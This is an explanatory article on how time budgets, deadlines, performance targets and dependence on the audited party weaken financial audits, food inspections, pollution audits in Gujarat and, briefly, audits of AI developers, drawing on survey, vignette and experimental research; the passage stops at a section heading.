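# How performance metrics and deadlines affect the independence of safety and quality audits

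## What makes an audit independent, and how time, money and targets act on it

An audit is a check of a product, process or set of accounts against a stated standard by an auditor, a person or organisation that did not produce what is being checked. The most familiar kind is the yearly examination of a company's accounts, but food inspectors, engineers who certify aircraft and teams that test artificial intelligence (AI) models before release do the same kind of work. The public relies on all of them because few people can check for themselves. Most audits end in a sign-off, which records that a check is complete or that a product may go ahead. A manager can count sign-offs and set dates for them without knowing how much work went into each one. This leaves room for premature sign-off, which means marking a step as done when nobody did it.

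Auditors rarely examine everything. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes the auditing of accounts as independent verification of their fairness, and adds that economical auditing depends on getting reliable information at low cost, which is why auditors use statistical sampling. A company may issue a million invoices in a year, and its auditor checks a few hundred and infers the state of the rest. The number the auditor can check depends on the hours available, which depend on a fee or a budget. Time budget pressure is the strain of having fewer hours than the work needs, and deadline pressure is the strain of a fixed date by which the work must end. They often occur together, though a team with a generous budget can still face a deadline that is too close.

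### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent when they are free to choose what to examine and to report what they find, without harm to their pay, career or future work. Financial regulators have usually started from a narrower idea, the auditor's state of mind. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote its rules in 2000, it kept the general understanding of independence as "a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias". Under the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, auditors lack independence in fact if direct evidence shows that they are biased, and in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that they cannot judge impartially.

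The appearance test exists because outsiders can seldom observe objectivity directly. The SEC gave a second reason, which it took from the Supreme Court. Accurate accounts are not enough, since investors who doubt the auditor will not act on them. Appearance does not always match fact. An accountant who owns shares in a client may be scrupulously fair, while one with no visible tie may be afraid of the client's finance director. Accountants must meet the general standard even where no specific prohibition covers their conduct, as the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* explains in a 2019 answer about gifts and entertainment.

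The international code for accountants has the same two parts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists five threats: self-interest, self-review (auditors checking their own earlier work), advocacy (arguing the client's case), familiarity and intimidation. Shortage of time is not one of them. An auditor with no shares in the client, no friends there and two days for a two-week job would face none of the five threats but could still miss most of what is wrong.

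### Employee, outside firm, public inspector

An auditor's freedom depends largely on who pays them. Employees of the audited company know the product best and can usually get at the records, but their promotions depend on managers who may want the audit finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, accepts that an internal audit department can have some distance from product teams, but argues that such a department alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. It describes a structural conflict of interest in which safety staff come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early, to keep a launch on schedule.

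An outside audit firm is not part of the company's chain of command, but in most financial audits the company hires and pays it. For that reason, the Cohen Commission, which reported in 1978 for the American accountants' professional body, called complete independence a practical impossibility (cited in Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter?*). *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the campaigning group POGO, calls the arrangement a fundamental conflict of interest and contrasts it with the Supreme Court's demand that the accountant act as a "public watchdog" with total independence from the client.

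Public inspectors work for the state, so they cannot lose a client by reporting a fault. Time pressure is more likely to weaken their independence, because a legislature or agency head decides how many inspectors there are and how many sites each must cover. They may also rely on the company they inspect for technical knowledge the agency lacks.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

A definition from accounting research separates these weaknesses neatly. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's judgement, that the auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count it among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater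 assurance of high-quality financial reporting. That is broader, but it does not separate an auditor who saw nothing from one who kept quiet. DeAngelo's joint probability does, once it is written as a product:

audit quality = P(find) × P(report, given found)

A short schedule mainly lowers the chance that an auditor finds a problem, while dependence on the audited party for pay or career mainly lowers the chance that the auditor reports it. A fixed launch date can lower both, because it cuts the time for looking and turns any late finding into a delay that somebody will blame on the auditor.

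Suppose a product has a fault that shows in 1% of test runs. The chance that 300 runs all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95%. If the schedule leaves room for only 50 runs, the chance of seeing it falls to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the auditor also reports only half of the faults found, the chance that this fault reaches the report is about 48% with 300 runs and about 20% with 50.

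Because the factors multiply, improving one does not make up for a low value of the other. An auditor who is completely free to speak but has only 50 runs still misses the fault about three times in five. A short schedule reduces the chance of seeing rarer faults proportionally more. A fault that shows in 1 run in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in 300 runs and a 5% chance in 50. These figures slightly overstate the auditor's chance of finding a fault, because they assume that the runs are independent of one another and that the auditor recognises the fault on sight. In real testing, both assumptions often fail.

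A customer can use the same numbers to work out how much a clean report should reassure them. Suppose the customer thinks the product is equally likely to have the 1% fault or no fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a clean report from the auditor with 300 runs and full freedom to report, the chance of the fault falls from 50% to about 5%. After a clean report from the auditor with 50 runs who reports only half of the faults they find, it falls only to about 45%, although the two reports may look identical.

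In practice, the factors in the formula overlap. Dependence lowers the chance of finding a problem as well as the chance of reporting it, because an auditor who doesn't want bad news can look where problems are unlikely. Pressure to narrow the scope of a test has the same effect. Haste can also weaken reporting. If a test fails once in 50 runs, a project manager can easily dismiss the failure as a fluke, and an auditor who has no time to reproduce it has little evidence to offer in response.

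### How dependence on a client works, and how strong it is

DeAngelo's account of the second factor rests on the economics of repeat business. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the argument. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year and can do later audits more cheaply, so firms bid for new clients at less than the first year's cost, expecting to recover the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor caught shading a report for one client may lose the others too. Large firms have more clients to lose, so DeAngelo inferred that they would be more independent.

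Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve was large, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach was vague. The second objection matters for the formula because a reputation worth protecting gives a firm a reason to report breaches, but does not by itself give it the time to find them. It is plausible that such a firm will budget more hours, but that would have to be shown separately.

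Reynolds and Francis tested whether dependence on fees makes auditors lenient. They studied local offices of the five largest accounting firms, because a client that is trivial to the whole firm can matter a great deal to one office. The largest client of each firm accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited nationally, whereas the average client in the sample made up about 8% of the sales that its local office audited. Of 6,747 American companies in fiscal 1996, 2,439 had losses or negative cash flow. Auditors gave 224 of these, or 9.2%, a "going concern" report, the formal warning that a company may not survive the next year. The clients that mattered most to an office were more likely to receive this warning, whereas they would have been less likely to if dependence made auditors lenient.

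The paper's explanation was that auditors fear lawsuits and lost reputation, and that these fears grow with the size of the client. Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence against part of the reasoning behind its new rule. The paper counts against the simple view that whoever pays gets the report they want, but it covers one year and assumes, without showing, that auditors treat their small clients objectively. It also concerns a trade in which a negligent auditor can face ruinous damages. Where nobody can sue the auditor, or nobody would learn of the lapse, these fears may be missing.

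The SEC went ahead. It was less worried about the audit fee than about the other work that auditors sold to the same clients. At the five largest firms, revenue from management advice and similar services passed $15 billion in 1999, about half of their total revenue, up from 13% in 1981. The SEC listed particular services, including some valuation work, that an auditor could not provide and still count as independent, but it did not ban all non-audit work.

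Financial audits look better or worse depending on what is measured. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that auditors' opinions are highly accurate and that material misstatements seem to be getting rarer. It puts the market value lost around disclosures of serious errors at about 2.5 basis points, or 0.025%, of average annual market value. Yet inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors of listed American companies, had found deficiencies in 46% of cases, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". These findings are compatible because inspectors judge the auditor's work, while the accuracy of an opinion also depends on the accounts. If most companies keep honest books, an auditor who barely looks will still be right most of the time. A long run without scandal is therefore weak evidence about P(find),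 and corrections to past accounts include only the errors that somebody noticed.

### What happens to a measure when people are paid for it

Targets affect audits differently from time and money. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give this as the original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a closely related point about social statistics, that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noticed the problem first, but the order is arguable, since the paper usually cited for Campbell dates from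 1979 and the one for Goodhart from 1975.

Scrapbox's *キャンベルの法則*, a wiki page on Campbell's law, uses the standard example of school examinations. A test score is a fair guide to what pupils know when nothing depends on the result. Once a school's funding depends on the score, teachers drill the questions that come up and drop what the test leaves out. Scores rise but become a less accurate measure of what the children have learned.

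This can affect an audit through targets set for either the manufacturer or the auditor. If a manufacturer rewards its engineers for passing a particular test, they will tune the product to that test, and an auditor who relies on the test will see fewer faults even if just as many remain. P(find) falls even though the schedule is no shorter. If an agency praises inspectors for the number of sites they close each month, it will get more closures and less time spent at each site. Finding a fault will also lower an inspector's count, because the paperwork for one bad site takes as much time as several good ones.

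### The main safeguards

Regulators and companies have tried a fairly small set of remedies, most of them aimed at the second factor:

- Choice of the auditor by someone other than the audited party stops a company from shopping for a lenient one.
- Separate funding, from a common pool or a public budget, means that an unwelcome report does not cost the auditor its fee.
- Rotation replaces the auditor after a set term, before familiarity and the hope of renewal build up, at the price of a newcomer who must learn the business again.
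- Backchecks are second, independent measurements that test whether the first auditor told the truth.
- Protected reporting lets an auditor take a finding past the managers it embarrasses without fear of dismissal.
- Power to stop the work lets an auditor hold a product back until the check is complete.

These remedies work better in combination. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough, because the auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access to the company, depends on a favourable report. Supervision of auditors is a further safeguard, but governments can weaken it. Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, reported that on 9 June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to rescind a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality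 control.

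## Accountants and food inspectors: what too little time does to a check

Before an audit starts, a manager splits the job into steps, such as counting stock or confirming what customers owe, and budgets hours for each. The total has to fit the fee, so firms that compete on price trim the hours to win or keep a client. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) describes partners who set tight budgets knowing that their staff will do their best to meet them. The pressure on the fee then falls on the most junior people in the team. A senior manager told Nehme and colleagues that some firms "buy" audits, performing them at a loss to gain market share.

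Auditors ought to spend more hours on riskier clients. But Houston (1999), as summarised by Nehme and colleagues, found that senior auditors responded less to a client's risk when the fee was under pressure. The shortage of time can therefore be worst for the clients where a fault is most likely.

Auditors use timesheets to separate chargeable hours, which they work for clients, from hours spent on training or office business. Managers compare the chargeable hours with the budget, and firms consider the result when deciding whom to promote. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) reports this practice at both American and European firms, and says that missing a budget without a superior's support can harm an auditor's career.

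An auditor who is about to exceed the hours budgeted for a step can ask for more. If the manager refuses, the auditor can finish the step and either record every hour, which exposes the overrun, or record only some of them, which accountants call under-reporting. The auditor can also sign off the step before finishing it.

### How a false time sheet shrinks the next budget

Under-reporting hours can harm the next year's audit, because the firm plans it from recorded hours that are too low. In the current year, the client still gets a complete check and the firm gets some free labour.

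Suppose an audit step needs 100 hours but has a budget of 80. The senior auditor works 100 hours but records only 84, leaving out 16 worked at home. The next year's planner therefore sees an overrun of 4 hours instead of 20. If the client has meanwhile negotiated 5% off the fee, the planner may cut 5% from the 84 recorded hours, which brings the budget back to about 80. The new senior auditor is then also 20 hours short, but from the records, the previous one appears to have nearly met the budget.

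Arnold and colleagues describe this loop in general terms. Planners put false hours into the budget and cut it further to raise efficiency or satisfy the client, so more auditors miss the new budget and more of them under-report. The firm also charges too little for its current audits and bids too low for new ones. Otley and Pierce surveyed audit seniors in Ireland in 1996 and found that teams would have met their budgets far less often without under-reporting and cutting corners. Once recorded hours affect promotion, they stop measuring how long the work takes, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

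Auditors know that they under-report their hours. Nehme and colleagues sent questionnaires to 167 auditors at the four largest accounting firms in the UK and got 145 usable replies, from trainees up to partners. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), with 3 for no opinion. They agreed that auditors should not under-report even on a tight budget (average 1.69), but also that their colleagues knowingly do so (2.40). They most readily recognised the method of doing a client's work in their own time (2.01). They were less sure that auditors move hours into a non-chargeable category (2.77), and on balance they disagreed that auditors charge the hours to another client (3.33).

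They also doubted that firms booked enough time for a job. A senior auditor told Nehme and colleagues that firms usually book time for fieldwork but not for review, coaching or meetings, and assume that staff "will face no challenges".

Deadlines may cause auditors more stress than time budgets do, but harm audits less. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget*, seniors reported deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. Yet both seniors and junior staff linked budget pressure more closely with poor audits and under-reporting. One possible reason is that a deadline binds the whole team, which can openly work late or bring in more people, whereas a budget overrun appears against one person's name. However, the British respondents thought that deadlines had become tighter (2.22) and leaned towards the view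 that they interfere with conducting an audit properly (2.57).

### How often auditors sign for work they have not done

Under-reporting hours leaves the check intact, at least for that year, but premature sign-off puts a test on file that nobody completed. Rhode (1978) surveyed 1,526 American accountants about premature sign-off. *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off* (Bernardi and Arnold, 1996) reports that a majority had at some time signed off a required step without doing the work there or elsewhere in the audit.

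Raghunathan (1991), McNair (1991) and Reckers and colleagues (1997) asked American auditors similar questions. Bernardi and Arnold, and later Arnold and colleagues, instead used vignettes, which are short invented cases where respondents estimate what the person described will do.

| Study | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode | 1,526 American accountants | Ever having done it | A majority |
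| Raghunathan | 409 American auditors | Having done it at some point in their career | About 58% |
| McNair | 150 American junior staff | Doing it, even rarely | 20.7% |
| Reckers and colleagues | 119 American seniors | Having done it in the past year | 78% |
| Bernardi and Arnold | 494 American seniors and managers | The chance that another auditor stops at the budget and signs | 6.8% |
| Arnold and colleagues | 200 European managers and partners | The chance that another auditor signs with the work unfinished | 24.9% |

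The low figures can be consistent with the high ones, because some describe a single occasion and others a year or a career. If an auditor has a 6.8% chance of signing early each time a step overruns, the chance of having done so at least once after ten overruns is 1 − 0.932^10, or about 51%. After fifteen it is about 65%. This calculation assumes that the occasions are independent and that all auditors are alike, but it shows how most auditors could have signed early at least once even if they rarely do so on any one occasion. It does not explain why McNair's figure is so much lower than that of Reckers and colleagues.

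In the American vignette, a senior auditor checking a client's inventory can see that she has been given too few hours, but her supervisor calls the budget reasonable and refuses to change it. Respondents from 40 offices of five of the six largest firms divided 100 points among four things she might do, according to how likely they thought each was. On average, they gave 32.8 points to finishing the work and recording every hour, the only option that would give the firm a true record. They gave 41.3 to finishing it and recording some of the extra time, about 19 to finishing it and recording none of the extra time, and 6.8 to stopping at the budget and signing.

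Arnold and colleagues gave nearly the same case to auditors in Denmark, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They added three options in which the auditor works past the time budget but signs without finishing the step. Respondents assigned a total of 24.9 points to the options that left work unfinished, and 73% gave unfinished work at least some chance.

Europeans gave 6.7 points to stopping at the budget, almost the same as the Americans. The other 18 points went to choices that the American questionnaire did not offer, so the results don't show that Europeans are nearly four times as likely to cut corners. The American figure probably understates unfinished work in general.

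The European answers varied a good deal by country. British respondents put about 34 points on unfinished work and Spanish respondents about 10. Arnold and colleagues link such differences to national culture, particularly how individualistic a country is. Seven national averages are weak evidence for that link, and the Spanish average comes from only 16 people.

Bernardi and Arnold's vignettes also described the whole audit as either slightly or well over budget, which made no significant difference to the estimates. Respondents thought a senior with a reputation for often missing budgets was more likely to hide part of the overrun (44.3 points against 38.5), but no more likely to sign off early (6.8 in both cases). Arnold and colleagues likewise found that reputation affected hidden hours but not early sign-off, so auditors seem to protect a weak record mainly by working unreported hours.

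### Self-reports and invented cases

These studies collected opinions about auditors' behaviour and did not observe auditors at work. Small changes in wording affect the answers. On the British questionnaire, respondents had no clear view on whether colleagues under budget pressure sign off required steps without completing them (3.17), but they disagreed that colleagues declare in their working papers that they performed a control when they did not (3.89). The two statements describe nearly the same act, though the second sounds more like lying.

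Answers also differed by rank. Trainees, who do much of the detailed work, denied false declarations more firmly than experienced auditors did (4.19 against 3.72). Experienced auditors, who give the orders, were less willing than trainees to agree that superiors tell staff to work faster (2.46 against 2.08). Each group was less willing than the other to acknowledge its own faults. Nehme and colleagues take their results to suggest that auditors hide time but mostly keep the technical work sound. The averages are too close to the middle of the scale to give much confidence that the technical work is mostly sound.

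Vignettes avoid some of this because they are about somebody else. Bernardi and Arnold point to an earlier study by Margheim and Pany in which auditors consistently said they would be less likely than a typical assistant to sign off early or hide hours. Answers about another person may therefore reveal what respondents would do themselves, but they may also reflect cynicism about colleagues. In the European study, a contact person at each office handed out and collected the questionnaires, which could have made some respondents careful in their answers.

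Vignettes are better at showing what changes a decision than how often the decision occurs. Researchers give two similar groups the same story with one detail changed, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail. Neither surveys nor vignettes show how many errors in company accounts went undetected because an auditor skipped a step. Auditors may well skip the steps that matter least. The British respondents leaned towards saying that early sign-off happens mostly in low-risk areas (2.58), though auditors could misjudge which areas are low-risk.

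### Supervisors, penalties and outside oversight

An auditor's work is reviewed, usually by a supervisor, who may discover a false sign-off. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response*, Hyatt and Taylor (2013) tested how supervisors respond when they do. They varied how tight the time budget was and whether the junior auditor had acted on purpose or had misunderstood the task. Supervisors were less willing to report a false sign-off when the budget was tight or when the junior had misunderstood the task.

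Leniency towards an overworked junior is humane, but it can add to the harm that time pressure does to a check. The junior is more tempted to skip a step, and whoever notices is less likely to report it, even though the client has put no pressure on anyone.

Audit firms forbid both practices, sometimes under threat of dismissal. Some have also tried to remove the reason for hiding hours, by paying overtime or by building several hundred hours of it into the basic salary. Bernardi and Arnold judged in 1996 that both practices had stayed about as frequent as they were in Rhode's survey. But respondents at firms that included overtime in the basic salary expected more honest reporting than respondents at firms that paid for overtime as it was reported or didn't pay for it. Perhaps managers have less reason to discourage staff from recording hours the firm has already paid for.

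Penalties seem to deter the more serious offences. Arnold and colleagues sorted the results of McNair's survey by how firms punished each act. Of her respondents, 62.7% admitted under-reporting, which usually went unpunished, 43.3% admitted failing to pursue questionable items, which could lead to a talk with a superior, and 20.7% admitted premature sign-off, which could get them fired. The pattern is only suggestive, because people might avoid the worst acts without any threat, and the threat of dismissal also discourages them from confessing.

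Svanberg and Öhman (2013), in *Auditors' time pressure*, also found that auditors in Sweden reported fewer acts that lower audit quality where firms enforced ethical norms with penalties, and more where firms demanded obedience to authority. Under-reporting of hours rose with pressure on the time budget but had no relation to ethical culture. A firm that wants accurate time sheets may therefore have to change the budget, since urging auditors to be honest does not seem to reduce under-reporting.

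The profession's outside safeguards address a different weakness. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, an audit committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees a listed company's auditor, which managers had often done. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, the auditor may not sell the client various other services, and the PCAOB inspects audit firms.

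These measures reduce the client's influence over the auditor, but none sets a minimum number of audit hours. Their individual effects are also hard to measure because they were introduced together. The fall in material misstatements that Doxey and colleagues describe is consistent with the measures having helped, but the high rate of deficiencies in PCAOB inspections suggests that auditors still did too little work on some audits.

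In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule aimed more directly at time. It would have required firms that audit the larger listed companies to publish figures on their staff's workload and on how much of their audit work they did before and after the client's year-end. The PCAOB withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the SEC had approved it, and its June 2026 proposal to drop the outside expert on quality control would also reduce what it requires of firms. The workload figures would have let investors compare firms, but they would have come from the same time sheets on which auditors hide their hours, and a firm eager to look unhurried might have given its staff another reason to do so.

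### Food inspectors, whom no restaurant pays

Surveys of accountants cannot separate the effect of too little time from the effect of wanting to please a client, and they do not count missed faults. Public records of food inspections come closer to separating the two effects and to counting what was missed. The inspectors work for local health departments, so if they find fewer faults when time is short, the client's money cannot be the reason.

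*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) covers 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses. The 86 inspectors worked in Lake County, Illinois; Camden County, New Jersey; and Alaska between 2007 and 2015. The records give each inspection's start and end times and the violations cited, so Ibanez and Toffel could reconstruct each inspector's day.

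Citations would fall during the day even without tiredness if inspectors left the cleanest kitchens for the afternoon. Managers and inspectors told the researchers that there was little room for this, because each inspector covers a fixed territory, visits sites in the order they fall due, and groups nearby sites to save travel. A separate analysis by Ibanez and Toffel also indicates that such scheduling does not explain the decline.

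They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. In simplified form it is:

expected violations = exp(β₁ × earlier inspections that day + β₂ × risk of a late finish + β₃ × violations at the previous site + β₄ × trend at the previous site + controls)

The risk of a late finish is 1 if the start time plus the length of that site's last inspection runs past the inspector's usual end of day, and 0 otherwise. The trend is the change in the previous site's violations since its own last inspection. The controls include the inspector's experience, the time of day, the month and year, whether the inspector had been to the site before, and whether the visit was routine or followed a complaint. Because the terms are inside an exponential, each effect multiplies the expected count.

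Food inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, so the expected count on a fourth visit is about 9% lower than it would have been on the first. They also cited 5.07% fewer when a visit might run past the usual end of the day. Together, these effects should produce about 14% fewer citations on a fourth visit that risks a late finish than on a first visit with no such risk. The average inspection yielded about 2.4 violations, so the end-of-day effect amounts to roughly one fewer citation for every eight affected visits.

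Ibanez and Toffel give reasons why tired inspectors would look less thoroughly and report less. Inspectors have to take temperatures in walk-in freezers, question staff and remember which rule applies. Citing a violation then takes paperwork and may start an argument with a manager who has sales and reputation at stake. The records contain only what inspectors wrote down, so nobody can tell from them how many faults inspectors missed and how many they saw but let pass. The late-finish effect has a simpler explanation, since the departments discourage overtime and an inspector who stops halfway has to travel back the next day.

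In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel measured tiredness by how long an inspector had already spent on inspections that day. They again found that inspectors cited fewer violations as this time grew and when a visit risked extending their workday. The result therefore does not depend on counting visits, although the 3.15% figure comes from the earlier version.

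A rival explanation is that the kitchens were cleaner. Makofske, an economist at Murray State University, compared each establishment's results in surprise inspections with its results on days when it was not the inspector's first stop. The surprise inspections produced 21% more demerits and 31% more citations for critical violations. If word gets round that an inspector is in the area, kitchens visited later can tidy up, and a fall in citations would partly reflect cleaner kitchens.

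Advance warning seems less likely to explain most of what Ibanez and Toffel found, because their inspectors spent a substantial part of the day travelling between scattered sites. It also fits the late-finish effect poorly, since the model already controls for the number of earlier visits. Fatigue, however, could explain some of the gap that Makofske measured, because inspectors may have been tired by the time they reached the later sites.

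### What the previous kitchen does to the next report

Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors were also influenced by the site they had just visited, an effect that has nothing to do with payment. Each extra violation at one site raised the number that the inspector cited at the next, unrelated site by 1.51%, so five more violations than usual led to an increase of about 8%. Inspectors also became stricter when the previous site had deteriorated since its last inspection, but they did not become noticeably more lenient when it had improved.

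The researchers suggest that seeing a bad kitchen makes inspectors more suspicious and makes violations easier to call to mind. The records cannot confirm either mechanism, but they do suggest that two equally clean restaurants can get different reports because of where the inspector had been that morning. Even an inspector with no financial ties may therefore apply different standards over the course of a day.

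All these results rest on the assumption that inspectors miss violations but do not invent them. Ibanez and Toffel make this assumption because a citation needs evidence, and the inspectors they interviewed agreed. If it holds, a higher count means a better inspection, and the stricter inspection after a visit to a bad kitchen is the more accurate one. But if some strict inspectors cite trivial or doubtful faults, part of the gap in counts comes from excess severity.

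The researchers used this assumption to estimate what better scheduling could achieve. If the daily effects disappeared and the effects of the previous site doubled, inspectors would cite 11% more violations. That figure reflects both tiredness and the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection, and no manager can arrange for every visit to follow one. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also gives a more modest case, in which each effect changes by a tenth and citations rise by about 1%. That would be some 24,500 more citations a year if the country's one million food businesses each have one inspection.

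The researchers also estimated the health benefit, but this part is much weaker. A study of Los Angeles restaurants had found that a 5% improvement in compliance scores was associated with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They applied that ratio to an 11% increase in citations and got 44% fewer admissions across the US, or 22% if the newly found violations are half as dangerous as the known ones. They call the estimates illustrative. Even the lower one looks too high, because the national total of 128,000 admissions a year includes people who fell ill from food they cooked at home.

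Limiting or evening out the number of visits in a day costs little compared with the benefit, even if the benefit is a small fraction of these estimates. Inspectors told the researchers that departments could often do this at no extra cost. There is some room for it in the schedule, since inspectors made a single visit on 1,790 of the 6,880 working days in the data and five or more on 426. It would sometimes add travel costs, because departments group nearby sites, and splitting a group over two days means making the journey twice.

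## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed who appoints the auditors of all listed American companies at once, which left no group under the old rules for comparison. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's environmental regulator changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of about half the factories in a sample, and kept the other half under the old rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, believed this was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation anywhere.

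Gujarat has about 5% of India's people but 19% of its manufacturing output, and at the time of the experiment it had the country's two most polluted industrial clusters. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversaw about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily, because the Board's inspections seemed to be failing. Private firms audit the smaller of these plants. An audit team visits three times a year, for about a day each time, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sends its report to the plant and the Board.

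The court's scheme had several safeguards, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could close a plant that broke the rules and decertify an auditor who filed false readings.

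### Why a clean report was cheap

Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $210 to $320. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees. The researchers used the Board's charges for sampling and laboratory work to estimate that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, and about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At the prices plants paid, many auditors would have lost money by taking all the required readings.

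Some accounting firms also work at a loss to win clients, but their staff can make up the difference with unpaid hours, whereas a pollution auditor has to pay a laboratory. Many of the auditors the Board considered most reputable said they had cut back or closed their audit business and moved into consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The researchers described an auditor's choice with a simple model. In words:

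value of a report to the auditor = what the plant pays for that report + its effect on the auditor's reputation

The plant controls the first term, and the second depends on whether anyone checks whether the report is accurate. The Board rarely did. It thought the audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but they lost the case.

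### What the researchers changed

The researchers picked 633 plants that probably had to be audited from a Board list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants. They divided these at random into two groups, then dropped the plants that turned out to be exempt. That left 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the new system and 240 in the ordinary one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. They paid auditors from a central pool, at 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough for a thorough job and a small profit. After a random 20% of visits, technical staff from engineering colleges and similar institutions repeated the readings without warning. Half of these backchecks took place within six days of the visit. In the first year, auditors knew about the backchecks but faced no stated penalty for a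 poor result. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by accuracy and paid them 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on which third of the ranking they were in.

If the researchers selected visits for backchecks independently, a plant with three visits a year had about an even chance of at least one backcheck (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), and an auditor with ten such plants could expect about six backchecks a year. In theory, much rarer backchecks with much harsher penalties could deter cheating equally well for less money. Duflo and colleagues rejected that design partly because it would make bribery easier. With fewer backchecks, a cheat has fewer people to pay off and gains more from each bribe.

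### How a second reading exposes a false one

A single mismatch between an audit and a backcheck is weak evidence of dishonesty, since a plant's pollution changes from day to day. But if auditors are honest, their readings should sometimes be higher than the backchecks and sometimes lower, and over hundreds of readings the two sets should be similar. The researchers therefore also had readings taken at plants in the ordinary system, where auditors did not normally face backchecks.

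The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, was 150 parts per million. In the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range, and backcheck readings were generally much higher than the auditors'. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster.

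Auditors probably chose such figures because the plant would pass and the figures would still be believable in a heavily polluted district, where a very low reading might have raised questions. An auditor who has measured nothing also has little besides the limit to base a figure on.

To estimate how often auditors reported compliance falsely, the researchers pooled the audit and backcheck readings for all pollutants and fitted a regression, here in simplified form:

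chance that a reading complies = α + β₁ × audit + β₂ × new system + β₃ × (audit × new system)

"Audit" is 1 for an auditor's reading and 0 for a backcheck, so β₁ is how much auditors overstated compliance in the ordinary system, and β₃ is how much that overstatement changed under the new one. The estimates were 0.288 and −0.234. Auditors chosen by the plants falsely passed about 29 readings in every 100, and auditors in the new system about 5, a fall of 81%. These are net figures, because wrongly failed readings offset wrongly passed ones. In the simple averages for the ordinary system, 68% of audit readings complied, compared with 49% of backchecks, which gives a smaller overstatement of 19 points.

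| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Overstated compliance, water pollutants | 27 points | 11 points |
| Overstated compliance, air pollutants | 31 points | None |
| Organic pollution of wastewater at the end | About 300 mg per litre | About 150 mg per litre |
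| Particulates in chimney smoke at the end | Over 250 parts per million | Under 200 parts per million |

Timing might explain some of the overstatement in the ordinary system, because a plant that hires its own auditor could schedule the visit for a day when its treatment equipment is running. The auditor would then record an accurate but unrepresentative reading. But timing is unlikely to explain why nearly three-quarters of the readings fell in a narrow band below the limit, and the low price of audits suggests that auditors reported readings they never took.

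### Whether the plants became cleaner

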